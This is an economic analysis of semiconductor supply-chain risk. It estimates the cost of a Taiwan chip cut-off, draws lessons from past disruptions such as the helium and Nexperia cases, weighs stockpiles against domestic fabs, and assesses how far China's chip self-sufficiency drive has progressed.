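Losing Taiwan's chips is the disaster governments most often cite as a reason to build fabs elsewhere. Published estimates of the damage range from $0.5 trillion to more than $10 trillion, partly because they measure different things.

Varas and colleagues estimate that if Taiwan's foundries stopped completely for one year, the foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue, and the companies that make phones, computers, cars and other devices would lose $490 billion. The estimate excludes effects on the rest of the economy and is based on the 2019 market, which was smaller than today's.

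Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* estimates that a Chinese blockade would put more than $2 trillion of yearly economic activity at risk. Of this, $1.6 trillion is revenue of companies that use Taiwanese chips, assuming they would lose sales in proportion to the share of their chips that TSMC makes. Rhodium Group stresses that this is not an estimate of lost GDP. Revenue is larger than the value a company adds because it includes the cost of parts bought from other firms. But the estimate leaves out sanctions, military escalation and most knock-on effects.

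Bloomberg Economics estimates, in a report republished by Insurance Journal (2026), that a one-year blockade of Taiwan would reduce world GDP by 5.3%, or about $5.9 trillion. It estimates that a war between the United States and China would reduce world GDP by 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion, in the first year. In the blockade scenario, the loss of Taiwan's output cuts the supply of the most advanced processors by about 60% and of other processors by about 30%. Bloomberg assumes that every industry using those chips reduces production by the same percentage.

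The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of world output (the match with the GDP loss is a coincidence), so a 30% to 60% fall in their output would cost $1.8 trillion to $3.5 trillion. The rest of the estimate comes from lost orders at their suppliers, higher tariffs and a financial shock. In practice, a carmaker short of chips would put them in its most profitable models and leave out inessential features, and governments would ration the remaining chips. But some products need a particular Taiwanese chip, and their production would stop completely. Bloomberg estimates that world GDP would fall by more than 15% if all production that depends on chips halted during a war.

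The length of the disruption is equally uncertain. Bloomberg assumes a full year to make its scenarios comparable, but expects a real blockade to end much sooner. Chip inventories would run out within weeks, however, and idled fabs might need months to resume exports.

### The risk at which self-sufficiency pays

As insurance, self-sufficiency breaks even when the yearly chance of a disruption equals the yearly cost divided by the damage prevented. The updated estimate of the yearly cost is about $300 billion. Bloomberg attributes most of the blockade's $5.9 trillion cost to the chip shortage, so if self-sufficiency would prevent $4 trillion of it, the break-even chance is 7.5% a year.

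| Assumptions | Yearly cost | Damage avoided | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | $300 billion | $4 trillion | 7.5% |
| Lowest cost, at 2019 demand | $144 billion | $4 trillion | 3.6% |
| Highest cost, scaled by 2026 sales | $1,076 billion | $4 trillion | 27% |
| Blockade lasts three months | $300 billion | $1 trillion | 30% |
| Self-sufficiency prevents all losses from a war | $300 billion | $10.6 trillion | 2.8% |
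| SIA and BCG figures for both cost and damage | $144–268 billion | $490 billion | 29–55% |

The low figure for a war is misleading because domestic fabs wouldn't reopen shipping lanes, restore trade between the United States and China, or calm financial markets. The SIA and BCG figures are skewed in the other direction because they leave out damage beyond the device makers.

A yearly chance of 7.5% means a 54% chance of at least one year-long cut-off within a decade. Bloomberg considers both a full blockade and a war unlikely, though it gives no probabilities. Even for a government willing to pay twice the expected damage to avoid large losses, the yearly chance would have to be almost 4% to justify the cost. Worldwide self-sufficiency therefore looks too expensive as insurance against losing Taiwan's chips, unless the danger is much greater than Bloomberg believes.

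Counting two omitted factors, lost learning and the delay before protection begins, strengthens this conclusion. Foundries' revenue was about $214 billion a year in mid-2026, and before the pandemic about 60% of their revenue went on production costs. If lost learning raised those costs by 64%, the premium would rise by about $80 billion a year and the break-even chance would rise to 9.5%. If regions instead paid $300 billion a year from the start but were protected only after ten years, the break-even chance would be about 12% at an interest rate of 5%.

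Self-sufficiency could also affect the risk of a war over Taiwan. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, an earlier article on Bloomberg's estimates, argues that the enormous cost of a war gives every side a strong incentive to avoid a crisis. If China and the United States could both do without Taiwan's chips, each would have less to lose from a war.

Extra foundries outside Taiwan would be much cheaper than four complete supply chains. Varas and colleagues estimate that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Raising this by 45% for growth and spreading it over nine years gives about $56 billion a year, excluding operating costs. If these fabs prevented $3.5 trillion of the $4 trillion in damage, they would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a cut-off were above 1.6%. Going on to full self-sufficiency would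 cost another $244 billion a year and prevent only the remaining $0.5 trillion, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 49%.

The comparison is different for a country that expects the other regions to cut it off together. New foundries in Japan or Arizona would not help China under an American-led embargo, so China has a reason to pay for stages of production that the United States and its allies can safely buy from one another.

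## What past disruptions show about domestic production and resilience

How likely a disruption must be for self-sufficiency to be worth its cost depends on how much damage domestic production would prevent. Past disruptions give some evidence, because several hit countries that already made the product that ran short. Domestic production helped in a few cases, made little difference in others, and was sometimes what failed.

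### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

Carmakers cancelled chip orders in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed showrooms. Foundries sold that capacity to makers of laptops, phones and servers, so carmakers had to wait when sales recovered that autumn. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce carmakers' 2021 production by 7.7 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion. The US Commerce Department found that the median buyer's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

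Germany, Japan and the United States all had fabs that made chips for cars, but their carmakers lost production anyway. The fabs were running close to full capacity and had customers around the world. More capacity would have helped, but its location would have mattered little unless a government was prepared to order its fabs to serve domestic buyers first.

Toyota did better than most carmakers at first because its suppliers held a stockpile of chips. It had asked them to keep two to six months' worth after an earthquake cut off its supply in 2011. It avoided large production cuts until September 2021, when lockdowns in Southeast Asia stopped supplies of other parts as well and it reduced planned global output by 40%.

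The shortage eased as foundries switched lines to car chips and demand for phones and PCs fell in 2022. Governments had responded with large subsidies for new fabs, but few of those fabs had opened by 2023, when carmakers could again get most of the chips they needed.

### Failures inside producing countries

Chip plants at home can fail too, and the time they need to recover varies from days to months.

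| Event | Plant | Time to recover | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese earthquake, March 2011 | Renesas, Naka | over 2 months to restart, over 6 to restore supply | Toyota's output in Japan fell 78% in April, partly for lack of other parts |
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | Samsung, Austin | about 6 weeks | 300–400 billion won ($270–360 million) |
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | NXP, Austin | nearly 4 weeks to restart | about $100 million in sales |
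| Taiwanese earthquake, April 2024 | TSMC, several fabs | 3 days | NT$3 billion ($92 million) |

Samsung, NXP and Infineon all had fabs in Austin, and all three shut down when the city's electricity supply failed during the freeze. A buyer with contracts at all three would still have depended on a single power grid. The freeze came during the car-chip shortage. A month later, a fire disrupted production again at the Renesas plant in Naka, and output took until late June to recover.

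TSMC recovered quickly from the 2024 earthquake partly through preparation and partly through luck. Bean and Kuehn note in *Building Resilient Supply Chains* that the earthquake did little damage, but it struck Taiwan's east coast, and TSMC's main fabs are in the west.

Disruption also spreads between companies within a country. Inoue and Todo (2020), in *The propagation of the economic impact through supply chains*, simulated a one-month shutdown of all non-essential production in Tokyo, using data on the suppliers and customers of nearly 1.6 million Japanese firms. The simulated losses were twice as large in the rest of Japan as in Tokyo, and the total came to 5.3% of Japan's yearly GDP. Tokyo accounted for 21% of national production, but by the end of the month daily production across Japan had fallen by 86%. Japan never imposed such a strict lockdown, so nobody can check these figures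 against a real case. They still give a reason to doubt that keeping a supply chain within one country makes it safe.

### Materials that stopped arriving

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies made more than half of the purified neon that chipmakers use in lithography lasers, according to Bean and Kuehn. By mid-March both companies had stopped production. Prices rose sharply, but chipmakers had stocks and found other suppliers, and no major chipmaker reported closing a fab for lack of neon.

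Domestic production helped in this case because work on it had begun long before the war. South Korean steelworks already separated oxygen from air, and in late 2019 the steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC started a project to extract neon there too. Their first neon was ready in January 2022, a month before the invasion, and by October SK hynix said it bought 40% of its neon domestically. A country that started such a project only after losing its imports might have to rely on stocks and other suppliers for about two years.

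In 2019, during a political dispute with South Korea, Japan tightened licensing for exports to the country of three chipmaking materials, including hydrogen fluoride and photoresist. Bean and Kuehn report that the restrictions disrupted Korean firms and pushed them to develop more domestic sources. By 2020 South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen by more than 80%, and Japan's exporters had lost much of their business. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. It had continued to approve many shipments while they were in force, so South Korea never had to do without the materials entirely.

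China has much more control over gallium and germanium, two metals used in radio, power and optical chips. It began requiring export licences in August 2023, banned sales to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. The US Geological Survey estimated that a complete ban on both metals would reduce American GDP by about $3.4 billion, far less than the trillions at stake in Taiwan.

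Chinese licensing of rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric motors, did visible damage much sooner. China introduced it in April 2025, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run out of magnets. The think tank CEPA says that China also cut Europe off from part of the rare-earth supply that autumn, even though China was responding to American tariffs.

A new fab would not have replaced any of these materials. American imports of chipmaking materials are more concentrated by country than imports of finished chips. Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* reports that the United States gets at least half its imports from one country for 30 of the 69 types of goods used at the earliest stage of chipmaking, but for none of the 15 types of finished goods. Imports of early-stage goods are also 40% more volatile from month to month.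 A country that moves only fabrication home replaces chip imports with material imports that may be less reliable.

### Nexperia's divided supply chain

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and industrial equipment. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that the United States restricted exports to Wingtech in December 2024 and extended the restrictions to Wingtech's majority-owned subsidiaries in September 2025. At the end of that month, the Dutch government intervened to limit Wingtech's control of Nexperia. China responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants.

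Nexperia made its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. So Europe had the fabs but couldn't get most of the finished chips. *When the chips are down*, by the European think tank ECFR, reports that carmakers in Europe and America quickly warned of shortages. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada.

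China began allowing exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention. CEPA wrote at the time that business was more or less back to normal, but Nexperia remained split. Its Dutch headquarters could not use the Chinese packaging plants, and its Chinese operations could not get European wafers. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that the two halves were still separate more than a year after the dispute began.

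Nexperia's Chinese half started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025. It introduced a new manufacturing platform with Chinese partners by the end of March 2026 and reached early production in July and August. Its head expects the three main product lines to be entirely Chinese by the end of the year. A second source took about nine months to begin production, even though the chips are simple and many Chinese fabs could make them. The Dutch half has gained orders from customers who want a supply chain outside China, but it puts its damages at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Wingtech rejects the claim.

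### Helium and memory in 2026

Helium cools wafers during manufacture and has no practical substitute. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that Iranian strikes hit Qatar's main gas complex on 28 February 2026 and that the operator declared two days later that it couldn't fulfil its contracts. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also stopped shipments. The world lost about 30% of its helium supply, and the article warned that fabs might be affected within weeks.

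Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it got nearly 88% of its imports of helium and other rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). South Korea got 65% of its helium from Qatar. Yet in June TSMC, Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported little or no effect on production. In November a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any plant closing (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

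Chipmakers had several kinds of protection:

- **Stocks.** TrendForce reports that South Korean firms held about six months' supply. Gas companies also store helium in underground caverns, which together hold more than the chip industry uses in a year.
- **Recycling.** TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*.
- **Other suppliers.** By July the United States had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, as Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, found from customs data.
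- **Money.** Chip companies buy about a quarter of the world's helium and can outbid almost anyone else. A Moody's analyst quoted by Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, considers this the main reason they kept running.

The last of these shifts the shortage to other users. If supply shrinks by 30% and chipmakers still get all they want, hospitals, laboratories and others get less.

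The United States produces more helium than any other country, but this only partly protected American chipmakers. After the war began, US exports rose by 70%, and one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, limited its deliveries. Russia and China restricted exports to protect their own users. Such restrictions can make domestic production more useful to the country that has it, but they leave less for everyone else.

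The helium shortage hasn't ended. *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that spot prices had tripled by October. Some production and shipping had resumed, but Qatar expected a full recovery to take at least three years. Asian chipmakers now depend on the United States for much of the helium they used to get from Qatar.

Memory, by contrast, is scarce because data centres are buying so much of it. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) attributes the fall in sales of phone processors to expensive memory.

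China has a large and growing DRAM maker, CXMT, but Huang (2026), in *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed*, reports that carmakers in China face particularly sharp shortages. A domestic supplier doesn't necessarily reserve chips for domestic carmakers when data centres pay more. Industry sources quoted by Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with rising shipments, unless the sources mean the supply left for buyers outside the data-centre business.

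### A simulated pandemic without foreign inputs

Case histories can't show how the same country would have fared with a different supply chain. Bonadio, Huo, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar tried to calculate this for the pandemic in *Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic* (2021). Their model covers the industries of 64 countries and the trade between them. An industry's labour supply falls further when less of its work can be done from home and when the country's lockdown is stricter. The loss then spreads to the domestic and foreign industries that buy its products.

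Bonadio and colleagues simulated the Covid-19 pandemic and found that about a quarter of the average fall in GDP came through foreign supply chains. They then simulated the same pandemic with every industry buying all its inputs at home. The average fall in GDP was about 30% in both simulations, because domestic suppliers had lockdowns too.

The results for Spain appear in *Impact of COVID-19 on the trade of goods and services in Spain* (2020). Spanish GDP fell by 34.6% in the simulation, and disrupted foreign supply chains accounted for 9.8 percentage points of this. If Spain had made all its inputs at home, GDP would have fallen by 36.3%, because Spain's lockdown was stricter than those of its suppliers. (These figures are for a period of strict lockdown. Spain's GDP fell by about 11% in 2020 as a whole.)

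Suppose that 80% of the work on a product is done at home and 20% abroad, and that lockdowns reduce the work done at home by 40% and the work done abroad by 30%. If output falls in proportion, the country loses 38% of its output. If all the work were done at home, it would lose 40%. Self-sufficiency would reduce the loss only if the lockdown abroad were stricter than the one at home.

The simulation doesn't test deliberate denial by a rival, the danger that most concerns governments. An embargo cuts off foreign inputs but leaves domestic workers free to work. In the same example, a complete embargo would cut output by at least 20%, and by 100% if nothing could replace the foreign input, while a self-sufficient producer would lose no output. A rival can also choose to withhold the input that is hardest to replace. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a US congressional commission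 on China, calls for the government to map such dependencies immediately, because they can take years to undo.

Actual denials provide only limited evidence about this danger. The restrictions on South Korea, on rare earths and on Nexperia's exports were partial or were relaxed within months. American controls on chips for China have lasted much longer, but they also allow some sales.

### Why a chip embargo works more slowly than an oil embargo

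A country that stopped receiving AI chips would keep its existing computing power and lose only its planned growth, whereas oil is used up when burned.

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and expects 250 a year later. If deliveries stop for twelve months, it still has 100, which is 40% of what it planned. In general, after a cut lasting $T$ years,

$\frac{\text{actual computing power}}{\text{planned computing power}} = \left(\frac{1-d}{g}\right)^T$

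where $g$ is the planned yearly growth factor, here 2.5, and $d$ is the share of chips that wear out each year. Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model gives a rough idea of $d$. In 54 days, faulty accelerators or their memory interrupted the work 220 times on a system of 16,384 chips. If every interruption had meant a dead chip, about 9% would have failed in a year. The true figure is probably lower, since a restart or repair often fixes the problem.

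| Length of the cut | Share of planned computing power, no wear | With 9% yearly wear |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 78% |
| 6 months | 63% | 60% |
| 12 months | 40% | 36% |
| 24 months | 16% | 13% |

The country loses a smaller share of its planned computing over the whole year than at the end of it. If growth would otherwise have been steady, a twelve-month cut leaves the country able to do 61% of that year's planned computing. Its existing AI services can keep running, but it has less capacity for new users and for training larger models.

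The country can also recover quickly if it then gets as many chips as it had planned to buy. In the second year it would add 375 units and have 475, or 76% of the planned 625. A year later it would reach 90% of its plan. But if it gets only enough chips to resume growing by a factor of 2.5, it stays at 40% of its plan.

Some uses of chips lack this protection. A carmaker needs new chips for each new car, so its production stops when its stock runs out. A company that rents computing power in another country could lose access to it in a day. As Marciniak notes, accelerators depreciate quickly because more efficient ones replace them, so an old chip that still works may be too expensive to run when competitors have newer ones.

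### Stockpiles, second sources and home fabs

The three main defences differ most in how soon they help:

| Defence | When it helps | What limits it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | at once | it runs out, usually within months | interest, storage and ageing |
| Second source | within weeks if already approved, otherwise months or years | the supplier's spare capacity | higher prices and testing |
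| New home fab | after two years or more | imported machines and materials | billions of dollars a year |

A government that waits for an embargo before building its first fab will finish it too late to help in most disruptions. At the growth rate in the example, a country that received no new accelerators for three years would have about 6% of the computing power it had planned.

Stockpiles are cheap for products that change slowly. Suppose a car contains $500 worth of chips and that holding stock costs 10% of its value a year. Six months' supply then costs $25 a year for each car the company makes annually. If each lost car costs $5,000 in profit, the stock pays for itself by saving one car in 200 in an average year. Carmakers lost about one car in eleven to the 2021 shortage, so a stock that prevented the whole loss would be worth holding if a similar shortage happened every 18 years,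 or every nine years if it prevented half. According to a study cited by Bean and Kuehn, companies should expect disruptions of two months or more every five years. Companies have to build the stock before a shortage, though, because hoarding during one makes it worse.

Accelerators are much more expensive to store because they become outdated quickly. Suppose a country buys $50 billion worth a year and keeps six months' supply in a warehouse, always installing the oldest first. If the best chips improve by 41% a year, each stored chip is about 16% slower than the newest by the time it goes into use. The country would lose about $8 billion a year in performance and pay more than $1 billion in interest, which together come to nearly a fifth of its chip budget, for six months of protection.

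A country would usually do better to install accelerators as soon as they arrive than to stockpile them. The chips would be useful in the meantime, and the government could arrange in advance to reassign some of them to essential users in an emergency. If the country has its own accelerator fab, stocks of gases, chemicals and spare parts would be more useful than stocks of finished chips, because they keep their value longer and let the fab continue producing. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to stockpile, because each new generation of accelerators tends to need a newer kind.

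## China's programme and what it still imports

Although high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to stockpile, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before American export controls on it took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects the last of these to go into accelerators in 2026. After that, China's output of AI chips will depend much more on what Chinese factories can make. The government has been trying to expand domestic chipmaking since 2014, and has succeeded far more at some stages of production than at others.

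### Money, targets and purchasing rules

The government buys shares in chip companies mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The fund started in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion at the time), and a second phase in 2019 added about 204 billion yuan ($29 billion). Most of the government's investment in toolmakers came through the second phase, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The third phase, which began in 2024, has about $47.5 billion and has moved new money towards lithography and design software, Tom's Hardware reports.

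CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites an estimate of $150 billion for all public funding of the effort. The three phases total about $100 billion, so the rest presumably came from other sources, such as local governments.

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for Chinese factories to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment beat their 30% target, reaching 35%, up from 25% a year earlier. The equipment target was probably easier to reach because toolmakers have only a few potential customers in China, and many of those customers depend on state money.

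Chinese companies long preferred foreign chips because they were better, and official pressure did little to change that. The government now relies more on rules about what companies may buy. In 2024 it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Since the end of 2025, companies that add fab capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. CSIS reports that the government also plans to cap imports of advanced AI chips and discourages purchases of American accelerators, including Nvidia's H200, which the United States has agreed to let China buy.

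Like Brazil's market reserve for computers, these rules give suppliers customers whether or not their products are good. Competition within China partly offsets this, since at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips.

Newer targets are more ambitious. Thirteen leading executives set the industry a goal of 80% self-sufficiency by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). Some local governments have their own goals. In Hong Kong's The Standard, Zhong cites a Nikkei Asia report that Beijing is aiming for 100% by 2027. "Beijing" probably means the city, because the report concerns local governments and 100% by 2027 would make little sense as a national goal when the industry's own leaders hope for 80% by 2030. A city can't make every chip it uses, so the goal may be about where its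 data centres buy their chips.

### Accelerators

China is most independent in design. Huawei designs the country's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of them in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's figure for 2026 is 5.9 million. The newest Ascend, the 950, has about half the rated speed of Nvidia's 2022 chip, the H100. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

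Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations. Even if it does, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's best chip was about 7 times as fast as Huawei's in 2026, and it could be 17.5 times as fast in 2027.

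Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. The company plans to ship systems with up to 8,192 in late 2026. In the larger systems, data travelling between distant chips passes through several shared links, which can slow the work. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this slows them.

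Output figures for the other Chinese designers are much rougher. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips. CSIS lists Cambricon among companies with more than 10,000 shipments or orders, which is only a lower limit. Huawei's 800,000 would be about half of IDC's total for Chinese accelerators in 2025. CSIS cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese chips will take 50% of the home market in 2026; IDC put their share at 41% in 2025.

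China has also made progress in design software. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) point out in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that Huawei has released several phone processors since it lost access to American design tools. They took apart one of them, the Kirin 9030, and found only one set of the standard building blocks that engineers use to assemble a chip, whereas TSMC's customers can mix a compact set with a faster one. Ahmad and Wagner think China's smaller customer base and more limited design software explain the difference.

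### Fabrication without EUV

SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 with N+3, its most advanced process in mass production. Press reports often call N+3 a 5nm process, but Ahmad and Wagner class it as a third-generation 7nm process. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process, and about 18% fewer than TSMC's 5nm process. Nvidia's newest chips use a TSMC process that fits 224 million transistors into the same area.

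SMIC reaches this density without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines by repeating steps. A deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine can print lines spaced about 80nm apart in a single exposure, but the fins that form N+3's transistors are only 32nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes them as follows:

1. It prints a pattern of lines 128nm apart.
2. It coats the lines with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on their sides.
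3. It removes the original lines. Each leaves two thin walls behind, so the spacing is now 64nm.
4. It uses the walls as a new set of lines and repeats the process, which halves the spacing again to 32nm.

The finest wires, 32.5nm apart, also need this quadruple patterning. TSMC's N6 has wider spacing there and needs only double patterning.

Every repetition adds coating, etching and cleaning, and further exposures have to cut the lines into separate pieces. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, the fab needs three times as many lithography machines for that layer to maintain the same output. Each pattern must also line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. If 60 additional steps each ruined 0.5% of the chips, together they would ruin 26%.

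Large chips suffer most from defects. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the yield is

$Y = e^{-DA}$

where $D$ is the number of defects per square millimetre and $A$ is the area of the chip. Epoch AI gives the example of a process that yields 70% for a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. The same defect rate has very different effects on larger pieces of silicon:

| Area | Example | Yield |
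|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Phone processor | 70% |
| 400 mm² | One of the two main pieces in an Ascend 950 | 35% |
| 665 mm² | One of the two main pieces in the older Ascend 910C | 18% |
| 800 mm² | Near the largest size a machine can print | 12% |

This helps to explain a disagreement about N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3's yields will be too low for large data-centre chips, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei is using it for the Ascend 950. Huawei made the 950's main pieces much smaller than the 910C's, probably to raise the yield, which doubles in the example. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also suggests that smaller pieces and advanced packaging could make data-centre chips commercially viable.

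Goldman Sachs expects SMIC's yield on advanced chips to rise from 23% in 2026 to 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes an earlier estimate from the investment bank TD Cowen, which put the yield of SMIC's newest process below 20% when it was still on a test line.

Even a 23% yield would be enough for Huawei's present needs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below in 2026. Each wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 23% of them work, one wafer supplies 16 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take around 5,500 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's capacity. A shortage of SMIC wafers therefore doesn't explain why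 Huawei makes so few accelerators.

### Memory

Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output by the likely source of its memory:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile, which smuggling in 2025 helped to preserve |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
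| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chips with foreign memory make up 34% of these but a larger share of the computing power. If each 950 counts as half an H100e, the 950s provide about 540,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100e, and the 910Cs provide the other 340,000. Adding the 950DTs with smuggled memory raises the foreign-dependent part to 380,000 H100e, or 43%.

Huawei has adapted its chip designs to the HBM shortage. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei recommends it for processing users' prompts, which needs a lot of calculation but less memory traffic. Writing the answer requires the chip to read its memory repeatedly, so Huawei reserves its HBM for chips that do this work.

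The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is the least certain in the table. It assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC are already producing useful amounts of HBM. But in late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume yet. Huawei sells accelerators with what it calls its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer.

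Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could then make about 1 million H100e a year, only 1% of Nvidia's output by that time. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia might produce in 2028.

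### Machines and materials

Chinese toolmakers have gained most in etching and in depositing thin films, where they won more than 40% of Chinese fabs' spending in 2025. Naura, the largest, sold more equipment that year than America's KLA and became the world's fifth-largest toolmaker. Chinese toolmakers are weaker abroad. CSET calculates that in 2024 they had almost 9% of world sales in etching and cleaning tools and 7% in deposition tools, up from under 3% and 2% in 2019. They had less than 1% in atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips. TSMC plans to keep Chinese tools out of its newest production lines, according to Zhong, so Chinese toolmakers can't learn from the most demanding customer.

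The overall equipment figure of 35% covers one year's purchases. Chinese suppliers' share was only about 10% three years earlier, so they must have supplied well below 35% of the machines now running in Chinese fabs.

Lithography is much further behind. Chinese-made machines account for 18% of purchases, and most of those are for older chips and for packaging. China has begun to make immersion DUV machines, which use a layer of water under the lens to sharpen the image and which SMIC needs for 7nm chips. The state-owned company Aishengna planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML ships about 130 a year and intends to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. After that increase, 20 Chinese machines would equal about an eighth of ASML's output.

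The number also doesn't measure how well the machines work. The first ones are going to SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong, for testing, and Aishengna hasn't disclosed how many wafers they can process per hour or how precisely they align patterns. The Financial Times compared an earlier version with a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. Tom's Hardware reports that Aishengna still needs some critical parts from Japan. Japan could stop selling them. An older Chinese lithography company, SMEE, announced a similar machine in 2023, but no fab ever put it to use.

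China has no working EUV machine. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype of a light source for one. ASML's production machines have sources of about 600 watts. A lithography machine has to give each part of the wafer a fixed dose of light, so exposure with a fortieth of the power would take about forty times as long. Langdao Silex says that 90% of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years.

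Besides a light source, such a machine needs extremely precise mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer accurately, and all the parts have to work together for thousands of hours. A larger state-backed project in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light by early 2025 but had made no chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people familiar with the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

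Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) cites both materials and machines as reasons why full self-sufficiency is unlikely soon. In January 2026, Zhejiang province set five-year goals for making photoresists, specialty gases and high-purity metals for chips.

### What the published self-sufficiency rates count

Chinese self-sufficiency rates range from 8% to more than 100%, mainly because they count different things:

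| Rate | Originator | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% in 2025 | Reported by CSIS | Chinese-made share of all chips used in China |
| 35% in 2025 | China's semiconductor industry association | Chinese share of fabs' equipment purchases |
| 41% in 2025 | IDC | Chinese sellers' share of AI accelerators, by number |
| 8% in 2025, 66% in 2035 | Goldman Sachs | Home supply of wafers at 7nm and below, as a share of demand |
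| 104% in 2028 | Bernstein | Chinese companies' capacity to supply AI chips, as a share of demand in dollars |

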